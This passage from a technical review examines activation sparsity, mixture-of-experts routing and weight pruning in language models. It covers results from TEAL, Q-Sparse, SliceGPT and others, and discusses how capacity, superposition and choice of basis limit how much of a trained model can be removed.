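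In OPT models, which use ReLU, 96–97% of the values entering the MLP's last matrix are zero. The share is 1% in Falcon 7B, which uses GELU, and zero in Llama 7B, which uses SwiGLU. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that the switch away from ReLU gained little. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch with each activation function on 100 billion tokens, and the versions performed almost equally well.

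### Putting the zeros back

Swapping ReLU into a trained SwiGLU model without retraining ruins it, because the small negative values that ReLU sets to zero still matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues made the swap, then trained the models on another 30 billion tokens. In Falcon 7B, 94% of activations were then zero, and mean accuracy on nine tasks fell from 66.8% to 65.2%. Llama 7B reached only 62% zeros, and its accuracy fell from 68.4% to 67.1%. Operations per token fell by 38% in Falcon and 27% in Llama, though these are counts, not measured times.

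Llama had fewer zeros because more of its neurons received positive inputs, and the retraining barely changed those inputs. Subtracting 1 from each input before applying ReLU raised sparsity to about 95% with similar accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried adding ReLU after the normalisation layers, which puts zeros into the inputs of the attention and up matrices. This reduced Llama's operations by 56% in total, and accuracy fell to 66.4%.

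Later methods add a penalty on the size of the activations. *ProSparse* (2024) strengthens the penalty in stages and reports 89% sparsity for LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, with performance comparable to the originals and speed-ups of up to 4.52 times. Lomeli and colleagues let the user set the sparsity in advance. They replace Swish with a function that is identical for positive inputs and zero for negative ones, then train on

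$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{text}}+\frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{\ell}\|h^{(\ell)}\|_1$$

where $h^{(\ell)}$ holds the $H$ gate values in layer $\ell$. After each step, the training program raises $\lambda$ by 3% if sparsity is below the target and lowers it by about as much if it is above. The new function alone gave 69% sparsity and a loss 0.36% higher than that of a dense model with equal training. With a target of 90%, the model reached 89% and a loss 0.68% higher. Plain ReLU cost almost as much (0.65%) but reached only 76%.

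The computer still has to multiply by the whole gate matrix, since the result determines which neurons it can skip. If a share $s$ of the neurons is zero, the arithmetic in a three-matrix MLP falls by a factor of

$$\frac{3}{3-2s}$$

With an ordinary gate, 90% sparsity reduces a feed-forward layer's arithmetic 2.5-fold, and no level of sparsity can reduce it more than 3-fold. To get past this limit, Lomeli and colleagues built the gate from two thin matrices and a fixed matrix with a single 1 in each row. In a model trained with this gate from the start, arithmetic fell 5.8-fold at 89% sparsity, and loss was 0.93% higher than the dense model's. Converting an existing model, Qwen3-1.7B, raised its loss by 0.03 nats with the ordinary gate and 0.09 nats with the new one, which also removed 294 million weights.

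Measured speed-ups are smaller. With 90% sparsity and the ordinary gate, a 5.8-billion-parameter model ran 1.53 times as fast on a CPU. On a GPU, the MLPs alone ran 2.06 times as fast. The gate that needs less computation raised these figures to 1.88 and 3.31.

### Choosing what to skip without retraining the model

Another way to avoid computing the full gate is to predict which neurons will be needed for a token. *Deja Vu* (2023) trains small extra networks to do this for both neurons and attention heads, and reports that it more than halved the time per token without loss of quality. The method relies on the very high sparsity of ReLU models. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) says that about 5% of the neurons are active in such a model, so the predictor can select 20% to be safe and still avoid most of the computation. SwiGLU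 models are not sparse enough to allow that margin.

Liu and colleagues' own method, TEAL, needs neither a predictor nor retraining. It sets small values to zero in the input of every attention and MLP matrix. For each matrix, it runs ordinary text through the model and finds the threshold $t$ that a chosen share $p$ of the inputs fall below:

$$P(|x|\le t)=p$$

The share of activations that can be zeroed varies between matrices. The inputs to the attention and MLP blocks roughly follow a normal distribution, while the values inside the blocks follow a Laplace distribution, which has more values close to zero. By calculation, zeroing the half of the values closest to zero removes 3.3% of the sum of squares for a Laplace distribution and 7.1% for a normal one. TEAL therefore zeroes a larger share of the inputs to the MLP's down matrix than of the inputs to its gate and up matrices.

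The next table gives TEAL's results for Llama-3-8B. Accuracy is the mean across six tasks, and the speed-ups are for generating one text at a time on two kinds of GPU.

| Inputs set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy | Speed on A100 | Speed on A6000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original) | 5.87 | 68.07% | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| 25% | 5.94 | 67.73% | 1.11× | 1.22× |
| 40% | 6.21 | 66.21% | 1.25× | 1.42× |
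| 50% | 6.67 | 63.42% | 1.33× | 1.63× |
| 65% | 9.06 | 52.59% | – | – |

At 50% activation sparsity, TEAL raised LLaMA-2-7B's loss by 0.07 nats, while pruning half the weights with Wanda raised it by 0.22. Choosing which activations to zero separately for each token helps, but TEAL, like weight pruning, has a sharp limit, between 50% and 65% sparsity in most of the models tested. The first tokens of a text must keep all their activations, probably because they serve as attention sinks. TEAL also combines well with quantisation. LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity began to rise steeply at about the same sparsity with 8-bit weights as with 2-bit weights.

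An earlier method, CATS, sets a threshold only on the gate values. To skip 40% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights, it has to zero about 90% of the neurons, which raises perplexity from 5.07 to 43.8. TEAL spreads the zeros across all the matrices, and perplexity rises only to 5.22. Lomeli and colleagues' model zeroed almost as large a share of its neurons as CATS with almost no loss in performance, so a model can learn to work with very few active neurons even though a densely trained model can't do this.

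### Sparse activations during training

A top-$k$ rule fixes the number of active values. With $k=2$, the vector (3, −2, 0.5, 0.1) becomes (3, −2, 0, 0). Li and colleagues applied such a rule to the neurons of ReLU transformers and found that they performed about as well as the ordinary models for reasonable values of $k$.

In *Q-Sparse*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) apply top-$k$ throughout a language model. Under ordinary training, a value that top-$k$ sets to zero receives no gradient, so the weights that produce it don't learn from that token. Q-Sparse uses a straight-through estimator, which calculates the gradient as if top-$k$ had kept every value. Wang and colleagues report results comparable to dense models, both when training from scratch and when further training existing models. In their scaling law, sparse models do better than dense ones at the same inference compute.

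Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, returned to ReLU, added a penalty on activations, and trained models from scratch. Without the penalty, their 1.5-billion-parameter model used an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in each MLP, or 84% sparsity. With a mild penalty, it used fewer than 30, or more than 99% sparsity. Mean accuracy on seven tasks fell from 46.4% to 46.2%, and performance dropped noticeably only when fewer than 0.5% of neurons were active. These models trained on at most 40 billion tokens and scored below 50%, so the tests may be too weak to show what a more capable model would lose.

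The number of active neurons varies widely from token to token. Cetin and colleagues found that fragments of web addresses, and words such as "doesn" that make the next token easy to predict, activated the fewest neurons. Words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many more, as did the first tokens of a text. Within a layer, the token with the most active neurons often had more than ten times the average. A fixed $k$ would give every token the same number of active neurons.

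### Differences between model families and sizes

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues compared 13 base models from three families in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025). They used the top-$p$ rule, which keeps the largest values in a vector until their absolute values add up to a share $p$ of the vector's total, and zeroes the rest. For (5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5) and $p=0.9$, it keeps the first three values. They defined a model's critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy.

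The table gives the critical sparsity of seven of the models when the rule applies to the gate values, to the inputs of all three MLP matrices, or to the neurons' final values.

| Base model | Gate | All inputs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 23% | 35% | 50% |
| Gemma3-27B | 53% | 66% | 74% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 27% | 31% | 44% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 28% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17% | 37% | 47% |
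| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 55% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40% | 59% | 66% |

The sparsity in the last column is the hardest to use, because getting the neurons' final values takes two of the three multiplications unless an accurate predictor is available. Skipping inputs needs no predictor and saves work in every matrix, so Szatkowski and colleagues recommend it for models that are not retrained. They put the practical speed-up from activation sparsity at about 1.3 to 1.5 times. Speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them together, gives a speed-up of up to 4 times without changing the output.

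Most of the nine tasks have fixed answers, and tests on such tasks missed much of the damage from pruning. The critical sparsity also varied widely between tasks. When Szatkowski and colleagues tested a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B on written answers, sparsity sometimes lengthened its reasoning until it reached the token limit, and longer answers can cancel a gain in speed.

Lomeli and colleagues contrast their 90% sparsity with the critical sparsity of below 40% that Szatkowski and colleagues found for an 8-billion-parameter model. Much of that gap reflects the long retraining Lomeli and colleagues used. The limits also differ, since the 90% figure allows a 1% rise in loss and the other allows a 1% fall in accuracy. At the 90% target, accuracy on 12 tasks fell by 0.4 percentage points for Lomeli and colleagues' model and by 1.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B.

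Researchers disagree about whether larger models are naturally sparser. Critical sparsity mostly rises with size in the table, and Li and colleagues found that deeper and wider versions of T5 had a smaller share of active neurons. But in *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) found that sparsity varies with the amount of training data according to a power law and hardly depends on the number of weights. In Cetin and colleagues' models, the average number of active neurons fell from 39 at 0.5 billion parameters to 24 at 2 billion. This fits either account, because the larger model also trained on four times as much text. Luo and colleagues used their findings to train a 2.4-billion-parameter model with 93.5% sparsity, which ran 4.1 times as fast as its dense version.

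### Several tokens at once

Most of these speed-ups are for generating one text at a time. The GPU then spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, and it doesn't have to fetch the weights of skipped neurons. A commercial service usually processes many texts in a batch, and the GPU must fetch the weights of every neuron that any text in the batch uses.

If each token uses a random 5% of the neurons, the share of neurons that none of $t$ tokens uses is $0.95^t$. This share is 60% for 10 tokens and 0.6% for 100, so almost no neurons can be skipped for all 100 tokens.

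Neighbouring tokens tend to use the same neurons. In OPT-6.7B, which has about 97% sparsity, 1% of the neurons would remain unused after 150 tokens if each token used a random set. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that about half were still unused. They also restricted the model, for 16 tokens at a time, to neurons it had already loaded. This raised perplexity only slightly, while restricting the model to a random selection of neurons raised it much more.

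Some of this overlap would occur even if neighbouring tokens had nothing in common, because some neurons are active far more often than others. Suppose a tenth of the neurons are active on 41% of tokens and the rest on 1%. The average is still 5%, but after 100 independent tokens, 33% of the neurons remain unused, compared with 0.6% if every neuron were active on 5% of tokens. This matters for batches of unrelated texts, which still share the commonly used neurons.

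Even small batches reduce the savings. For one matrix in LLaMA-2-7B, Liu and colleagues could zero about 60% of the inputs with a single text, but only 38% at the same error with a batch of four. As the batch grows, TEAL turns into ordinary structured pruning, since it can zero only the inputs that are small for every text. For large batches, *Polar Sparsity* (2025) therefore seeks savings in attention instead. Each text has its own stored keys and values, so skipping a head for one text saves work regardless of which heads the other texts use. The paper reports speed-ups of up to 2.2 times.

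Extreme sparsity also helps because many neurons can stay unused across many tokens. At 99.5% sparsity, if each token's active neurons were chosen at random, 61% of neurons would still be unused after 100 tokens. Cetin and colleagues wrote GPU programs that process each token's active neurons separately, so a batch still avoids most of the arithmetic. Their sparse models processed batches of text 17–20.5% faster. If the MLPs account for two thirds of a model's arithmetic, skipping nearly all of the up and down matrices should make the model about 1.8 times as fast. Most of that gain is lost because GPUs handle scattered neurons much less efficiently than full matrices.

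### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token through only a few of its experts, has its sparsity built in before training. A small matrix called a router makes the choice:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector by its matrix, which gives one score per expert.
2. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights $g_i$, and the layer selects the $k$ experts with the largest.
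3. Only the selected experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs $E_i(x)$:

$$y=\sum_{i\in\text{top-}k}g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from 2025, selects 8 of 128 experts per layer and uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Judging by its name, the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses a slightly smaller share, about 3 billion of 35 billion. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) covers models that activate as little as 1 in 32.

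This design avoids several of the problems with skipping single neurons. The router selects experts before any of them run, so there is no large gate matrix to compute first. Each expert is a complete set of matrices, which a GPU can fetch and multiply efficiently. The weights also adapt to sparse use throughout training.

Large batches still need nearly all the experts. If each token used 8 of 128 experts chosen at random, only 0.2% of the experts would remain unused after 100 tokens. But the arithmetic per token stays low because the GPU can collect all the tokens meant for one expert and process them in a single dense multiplication. In a batch of 10,000 tokens, each expert would receive 625 on average. Grouping tokens like this is impractical for thousands of single neurons.

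Changing the number of active experts after training is harder. Lomeli and colleagues took a model that used two of its eight experts per token and trained it further with only one. Its loss was 0.09 nats higher than that of a model given the same amount of further training with two. Keeping both experts but setting 89% of the neurons inside them to zero raised the loss slightly less, by 0.08 nats. The success of mixture-of-experts models therefore seems to depend on learning with a fixed degree of sparsity from the start. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* found that the best learning rate also shifted with the share of active experts, even between models with equal active or equal total parameter counts.

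Mixture-of-experts models also face an easier comparison than sparsified dense models do, because designers usually judge them against dense models that need similar computation per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B can succeed by outperforming a dense model with 3 billion parameters, while a model sparsified with TEAL has to match the full model it started from.

A mixture-of-experts model is sparse only in which experts run. Each expert's weight matrices are dense, and all of them have to be held in memory, which takes about 60 GB for 30 billion parameters at 16 bits each. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B tolerate about as much activation sparsity as the MLPs of dense models, which means many neurons inside a selected expert still contribute little to the token.

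## Why trained weights leave little to remove

One-shot pruning severely damages most language models somewhere between 50% and 70% sparsity. Retraining repairs much of the damage, but the retrained model is at best slightly better than a small dense model with the same number of weights. Three explanations are possible, and each leads to a prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Capacity: training has filled the weights with information | Pruning destroys memorised facts early, and models trained on more text are harder to prune |
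| Superposition: many features share every weight | Pruning weakens many features slightly instead of removing a few completely |
| Choice of basis: the model's structure does not line up with its coordinates | Rotating the model first makes more of it removable |

More than one of these can be true.

### How much a weight can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million weights on invented biographies. Each person has a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender. These six attributes together hold 47.6 bits of information per person. With 10 million people drawn from 160 million possible names, the choice of names adds about 4 bits per person, so the whole set holds about 516 million bits (10 million × 51.6). They used a model's loss on the names and attributes, ignoring the wording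 around them, to calculate how much of this information it had stored.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly over 2 bits per weight, and none exceeded 2.3. Storing the facts about all 10 million people would therefore take about 260 million weights. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per weight. At 1,000 exposures, even models without MLPs stored about 2 bits per weight.

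Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random tokens, which leave nothing general to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. For $N$ sequences, the amount a model has memorised is

$$704\,N+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_i)$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the probability the trained model gives to sequence $i$. As $N$ grew, this amount levelled off at an average of 3.51 bits per weight for models trained in 16-bit precision. Training in 32 bits raised it only to 3.83.

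The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn English sentence patterns, which their count leaves out. Morris and colleagues also trained for longer. One of their models, with 6.9 million weights, had room for about 36,000 sequences. With that many sequences, each would have appeared about 57,000 times in training, by calculation. Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that training beyond 1,000 exposures would add much, so repetition may not explain the gap. They calculated the lower estimate from the loss and tested quantisation separately, although Morris and colleagues say the estimate came from quantisation.

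How much a weight stores also depends on the kind of data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that small transformers memorising random labels stored only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two main estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits, which is reasonable for facts but does not apply to every kind of content.

All these figures are far below the 16 bits that a weight usually occupies, so a model can have many spare bits without having many spare weights. This fits the finding that rounding, which discards some of the bits in every weight, does less harm than pruning, which discards whole weights, when both shrink the model to the same size.

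It is less clear that ordinary models are full, although their training text is certainly large enough to fill them. At 3.6 bits per weight, Llama 3 8B could store about 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. Morris and colleagues found that small models trained on real text memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to learn patterns that apply to many passages.

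When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded models they had filled with facts to 4 bits, capacity fell from 2 bits per weight to 0.7. Ordinary language models usually lose much less at 4 bits. Either they are not as full of facts, or the usual tests don't cover the rare facts that rounding destroys. A weight can also store something that no test covers. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 20 times less useful knowledge after 100 exposures to it.

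### Do facts go first?

If pruning removes stored information, it should harm the recall of facts more than skills that use information in the prompt. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* by using SparseGPT to prune OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion weights. The table gives the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of the dense models'.

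| Task | Sparsity |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions from memory (TriviaQA) | 30% |
| Other factual questions from memory (WebQuestions) | 40% |
| Trivia questions with a passage containing the answer | 50% |
| Search queries with a passage containing the answer | 60% |
| Questions with a passage that contradicts the true answer | 70% |
| Learning a linear classifier from examples in the prompt | 60% |

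The contradictory passages are the clearest test of whether a model uses the text it is given, because a model that answers from memory gets the questions about them wrong. Smaller dense models showed the same pattern, losing factual recall before in-context skills. This supports the capacity explanation, since the effect seems to depend on the number of weights rather than on pruning itself.

At 60% sparsity, a model with 30 billion weights still has 12 billion, and SparseGPT has adjusted them to make up for the deletions. Jin and colleagues' results therefore don't support their further conclusion that a "remarkably small set of weights" is responsible for in-context learning.

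In newer results, the order in which abilities fail is more complicated. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, pruning Phi-3 Medium to 50% sparsity with SparseGPT was enough to stop the model from benefiting from more solved examples in the prompt. After BEST pruned Qwen3-8B-Base to 70% sparsity and retrained it, the model kept 56% of its original score on factual questions (NQ-Open) but only 32% on maths problems (GSM8K), whose prompts contain all the information needed. Factual recall is more fragile than copying an answer or fitting a simple classifier, but long calculations can be more fragile than factual recall.

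The same Qwen model lost facts steadily as BEST removed more weights, and at 99% sparsity it kept 4% of its NQ-Open score. A limit on how much the weights can store would produce a decline like this. However, test scores do not measure how many bits a model stores, and a model may lose obscure facts before well-known ones.

### Do heavily trained models prune worse?

If the capacity explanation is right, models trained on more text per weight should also have less spare capacity. LLaMA models were trained on far more text than OPT models. Jin and colleagues give 77 tokens per weight for the first LLaMA-13B and 14 for OPT-13B. The next table shows how much 2:4 pruning with SparseGPT raised the loss of OPT and LLaMA-2 models, calculated from perplexities in *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024).

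| Size | OPT | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 billion weights | 0.18 nats | 0.46 nats |
| 13 billion | 0.15 nats | 0.37 nats |
| 66 to 70 billion | 0.09 nats | 0.41 nats |

LLaMA-2 loses more from pruning than OPT at every size, as predicted, but the two families also differ in training data and in design, including their activation functions (ReLU in OPT, SwiGLU in LLaMA-2). The learning-rate schedule could also be a cause, since it explains much of the apparent link between long training and damage from rounding. Pruning the same model at several points in its training, with the learning rate held constant, would be a cleaner test.

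### Many features in every weight

A feature is a property of the input that a model detects, such as whether a token refers to a particular person. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Their toy model compresses $n$ features into $m$ dimensions and tries to recover them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b)$$

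Each entry of $x$ is one feature. It is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Column $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. The loss is the squared difference between $x'$ and $x$, weighted by each feature's importance $I_i$.

How the model stores five features in two dimensions depends on how often the features are zero. If they are never zero, the model represents the two most important features in a dimension each and drops the other three. If they are zero 80% of the time, it stores four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

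Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$L\sim\sum_i I_i\left(1-\|W_i\|^2\right)^2+\sum_{i\neq j}I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The first term, which Elhage and colleagues call feature benefit, falls when the model represents a feature. The second, which they call interference, rises when two directions overlap. Without the ReLU, the interference from an extra feature always outweighs its benefit. The ReLU changes this by removing negative interference, and a negative bias $b$ can also remove small positive interference.

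In the pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, and other pairs have −0.81. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Adding a bias of −0.31 and applying the ReLU turns these into 0.69, 0, 0, 0 and 0. But if the first and third features are both active with a value of 1, the same steps give 0 for both of them and 0.31 for the second feature, which is absent. The arrangement works only because two features are rarely active together.

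Larger networks have much more room. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions have a typical dot product of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03. If 10 features are active, their combined interference with any other feature is typically

$$\sqrt{\frac{10}{1000}}=0.1$$

An active feature reads about 1. A threshold of 0.5 is five times the noise's standard deviation of 0.1, so among a million possible features, fewer than one on average would wrongly appear active. With 100 active features, the standard deviation would be 0.32, and about 57,000 features would wrongly appear active.

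### What pruning does to shared weights

Superposition matters for pruning because every connection between two features then spreads across a whole matrix. Suppose a matrix has to detect feature $a_k$ and write feature $b_k$, for $K$ such pairs. The simplest way to do this is to add up one term for each pair:

$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{K}b_k a_k^{T}$$

If the directions are random, almost every entry of every term is non-zero. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 connections, each of the million weights is a sum of 10,000 small contributions. Interference between the connections is typically $\sqrt{10{,}000}/1000=0.1$, compared with a signal of 1.

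The table shows the effect of pruning the smallest weights in this matrix. The values are calculated for random directions, and the last column assumes the remaining weights are scaled up to restore the signal.

| Sparsity | Strength of each connection | Interference after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 93% | 0.10 |
| 70% | 78% | 0.11 |
| 90% | 44% | 0.15 |

All the connections get weaker together, but none disappears. This would explain why a model still works after losing half its weights but fails quickly beyond that, since every later layer receives weaker signals from the one before. It would also explain why adjusting the remaining weights repairs so much of the damage. However, real features are not random directions, and the calculation leaves out how errors build up across layers.

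Pruning could weaken all features equally and still harm some tasks first, because a feature that is easy to detect can tolerate more noise than one just above its detection threshold. Jin and colleagues' finding that models lose fact recall before copying is therefore consistent with equal weakening. Tracking many known features through pruning would test this better than comparing accuracy between tasks.

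Elhage and colleagues suggest that a trained network may be a noisy imitation of a larger, very sparse one. If so, the simple sparse structure has more neurons than the trained network, and deleting weights from the trained network won't reveal it. They say it is very unclear how much their toy results apply to real networks.

### A lower bound on parameters

Storing features in overlapping directions takes very little space. In principle, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Computing with the features takes much more, as Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They consider networks that compute $m'$ output features, for instance by detecting whether two particular input features are both active. For several classes of problem, the network's parameters need at least on the order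 of

$$m'\log m'$$

bits in total. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters has the same lower bound, and a layer with $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features.

In the simplest case, the proof counts the possible tasks. Suppose a layer must rearrange a million features in an arbitrary order. The parameters must specify one of $1{,}000{,}000!$ possible orders, which takes about 18.5 million bits. At 2 bits per weight, that is about 9 million weights, or one square matrix about 3,000 neurons wide. The bound holds for any architecture, and Adler and Shavit extend it to networks that make some errors. They also construct a network for detecting pairs that comes close to the bound.

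The bound therefore limits how far pruning, quantisation and distillation can compress a model that still has to compute all the same features. Since it applies to the total number of bits, a model that loses weights needs to store more in each remaining weight. The bound doesn't show how close any real model is to the limit, because the constants and the number of features in a large model are unknown. It also assumes that the connections between features are arbitrary, so a network whose connections follow a simple rule could have a much shorter description.

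### Does a better basis reveal spare parts?

Ordinary training rewards accurate predictions and gives no reward for setting weights to zero. Many training runs also add weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, but rotating the residual stream leaves this sum unchanged. For example, a rotation can turn a row with a single 1 and 4,095 zeros into a row of 4,096 weights of ±1/64, and the squares in both rows sum to 1. Neither the loss nor the penalty favours the sparse row, although the Adam optimiser does treat coordinates differently.

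Ashkboos and colleagues used this freedom to compress models. Normalising the residual stream divides each token's vector by its length, which rotation doesn't change. If $X$ holds the vectors as rows and $Q$ is a rotation, then

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(XQ)\,Q^{T}=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(X)$$

SliceGPT can therefore rotate the stream, and the weight matrices to match, without changing the model's output. It chooses the rotation and then removes part of the model:

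1. Run calibration text through the model and record the residual stream before each block.
2. Find the stream's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which it varies most.
3. Rotate the model so that these directions become its coordinates.
4. Delete the coordinates with the least variation, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices.

The best directions differ between blocks, so SliceGPT also has to insert small matrices that convert the stream from one set of coordinates to the next. Slicing LLaMA-2-70B by 30% still leaves 51.6 billion weights, about a quarter fewer than the original.

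The rotation makes a large difference. When Ashkboos and colleagues deleted only a few of the smallest rows or columns without rotating first, perplexity rose into the thousands. The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity with rotation and without retraining.

| Model | Dense | 10% | 25% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.47 | 5.89 | 7.24 | 8.12 | 17.17 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 4.88 | 5.21 | 6.30 | 6.99 | 13.71 |
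| LLaMA-2-70B | 3.32 | 3.69 | 4.60 | 5.05 | 8.86 |

Even in the better basis, no large part of the model appears unused. Slicing LLaMA-2-7B by 25% raises its loss by 0.28 nats, more than the 0.22 from deleting half its weights with Wanda in the original basis. Ashkboos and colleagues note that small dense models outperform similarly sized sliced models of up to 13 billion weights. They also found that LLaMA-2's activations vary more evenly across directions than OPT's, which leaves fewer directions that are safe to remove.

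Multiple-choice scores improve with fine-tuning, but they also depend on the text used for calibration and fine-tuning. The dense LLaMA-2-70B averaged 76.6% on five tasks. With Wikipedia text for both steps, the model sliced by 30% averaged 66.1% before fine-tuning and 69.0% after. With Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that resembles the test tasks, the sliced model averaged 71.7% before fine-tuning and 74.3% after.

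SliceGPT looks for directions with little variation, so it doesn't rule out a different basis in which many individual weights are close to zero. But superposition limits what any rotation can achieve. Rotation preserves the angles between directions, so features that overlap in one basis overlap in all of them. No rotation can give each of the pentagon's five features its own axis in two dimensions. The activations inside an MLP also can't be rotated freely, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately.

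### The information in a mask

Even when pruning succeeds, the number of remaining weights makes a sparse model look smaller than it is. Training can choose which weights to keep, and that choice also stores information. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, define an effective parameter count which, up to logarithmic factors, is

$$p_{\text{eff}}\approx I(m;D)+\mathbb{E}\,\|m\|_1$$

The second term is the expected number of weights that the mask $m$ keeps. The first is the mutual information between the mask and the training data $D$, or how many bits the mask reveals about the data. A random mask reveals nothing. A mask found by training can carry up to

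$$H(S)=-S\log_2 S-(1-S)\log_2(1-S)$$

bits per original weight at sparsity $S$. At 90% sparsity this is 0.47 bits, or 4.7 bits for every weight that remains.

Kumar and colleagues explain why lottery tickets exist but are hard to find without training the full network. They prove that a network can fit noisy data with a smooth function only if its effective parameter count is large enough. A mask chosen before training adds little to that count, but one found by repeatedly training and pruning can add a lot. In experiments, small networks with masks from repeated pruning memorised more noisy examples than networks that had the same number of weights but used masks chosen before training.

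Combining this with the estimates of storage per weight gives a rough size for a sparse model. The middle columns of the table show this size if the mask carries as much information as it can and each surviving weight stores 3.6 or 2 bits. The last column shows the size of the dense model with equal loss, calculated from Frantar and colleagues' scaling law for T5 models pruned during training. All sizes are calculated as shares of the original model.

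| Sparsity | Weights left | With mask, 3.6 bits per weight | With mask, 2 bits per weight | Scaling law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 78% | 100% | 80% |
| 75% | 25% | 48% | 66% | 54% |
| 87.5% | 12.5% | 28% | 40% | 33% |

The scaling law falls between the two estimates at every sparsity, so information in the mask could explain why a sparse model performs like a dense one with more weights. The agreement could also be a coincidence, because real masks probably carry less than the maximum information and a model's loss doesn't depend only on how many bits it stores. Kumar and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the network fits noise in its training data. They note that language models that see each text only once don't do this, but they suspect that similar results apply.

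At 90% sparsity, the positions of the surviving weights could hold more information than their values. If so, a sparse subnetwork is harder to understand than you would expect from its number of weights, because an explanation would also have to account for which weights remain.

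## What pruning shows about separable skills and parts

The limits of pruning suggest an argument about how language models are built:

1. If a network consisted of simple, separable parts, it would keep working without most of its weights, or engineers could cut out one skill without harming the others.
2. Neither works well in language models.
3. Language models therefore do not consist of simple, separable parts.

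The conclusion follows from the premises, but a network can have separable parts and still fail both tests. The argument also conflates four claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What would show it |
|---|---|
| A few weights do all the work | The model works as before when the rest are gone for good |
| Each prediction uses few parts | Switching off the rest for that one prediction doesn't change it |
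| Different skills use different parts | Removing one skill's parts leaves the other skills intact |
| A person can understand the parts | Descriptions of the parts predict what happens when someone changes them |

A model can have perfectly separable skills and still be hard to prune. Suppose it consists of 1,000 small programs of equal size that share no weights, and each input needs one of them, so each input uses 0.1% of the weights. If the programs are needed equally often, deleting 700 of them makes the model fail on 70% of inputs, and deleting the same number of weights spread across all 1,000 could break every program. Conversely, a heavily pruned network can still mix all its skills together in the weights that remain.

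Cutting out a skill can fail even when that skill has a part of its own, because the part may not line up with single neurons. Take two skills with signals $a$ and $b$, which a layer stores in two coordinates as

$$h_1=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_2=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

A later layer recovers $a$ from the sum of the coordinates and $b$ from their difference. If $h_2$ is deleted, the later layer computes $(a+b)/2$ for both, so each skill loses half its signal and picks up half of the other's. Removing the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ instead would delete $a$ and leave $b$ unchanged.

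Skills can also share parts. If a model uses the same addition routine for accounting and physics, deleting that routine harms both skills, even if the routine is simple.

### Do trained networks have weights to spare?

Text always contains more patterns to learn, which is a reason to doubt that a trained network relies on only a few of its weights. If a network can learn grammar with a tenth of its weights, further training will use the rest to learn progressively less useful patterns and eventually to memorise single facts. On this view, reports that most weights are dispensable come from models trained too little to use all their weights, or from tests that miss the damage pruning causes.

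Earlier results give some support to both suspicions. LLaMA-2 models were trained far more than OPT models and lose more performance when pruned. A retrained sparse model can have a tolerable loss and still fail almost every maths problem.

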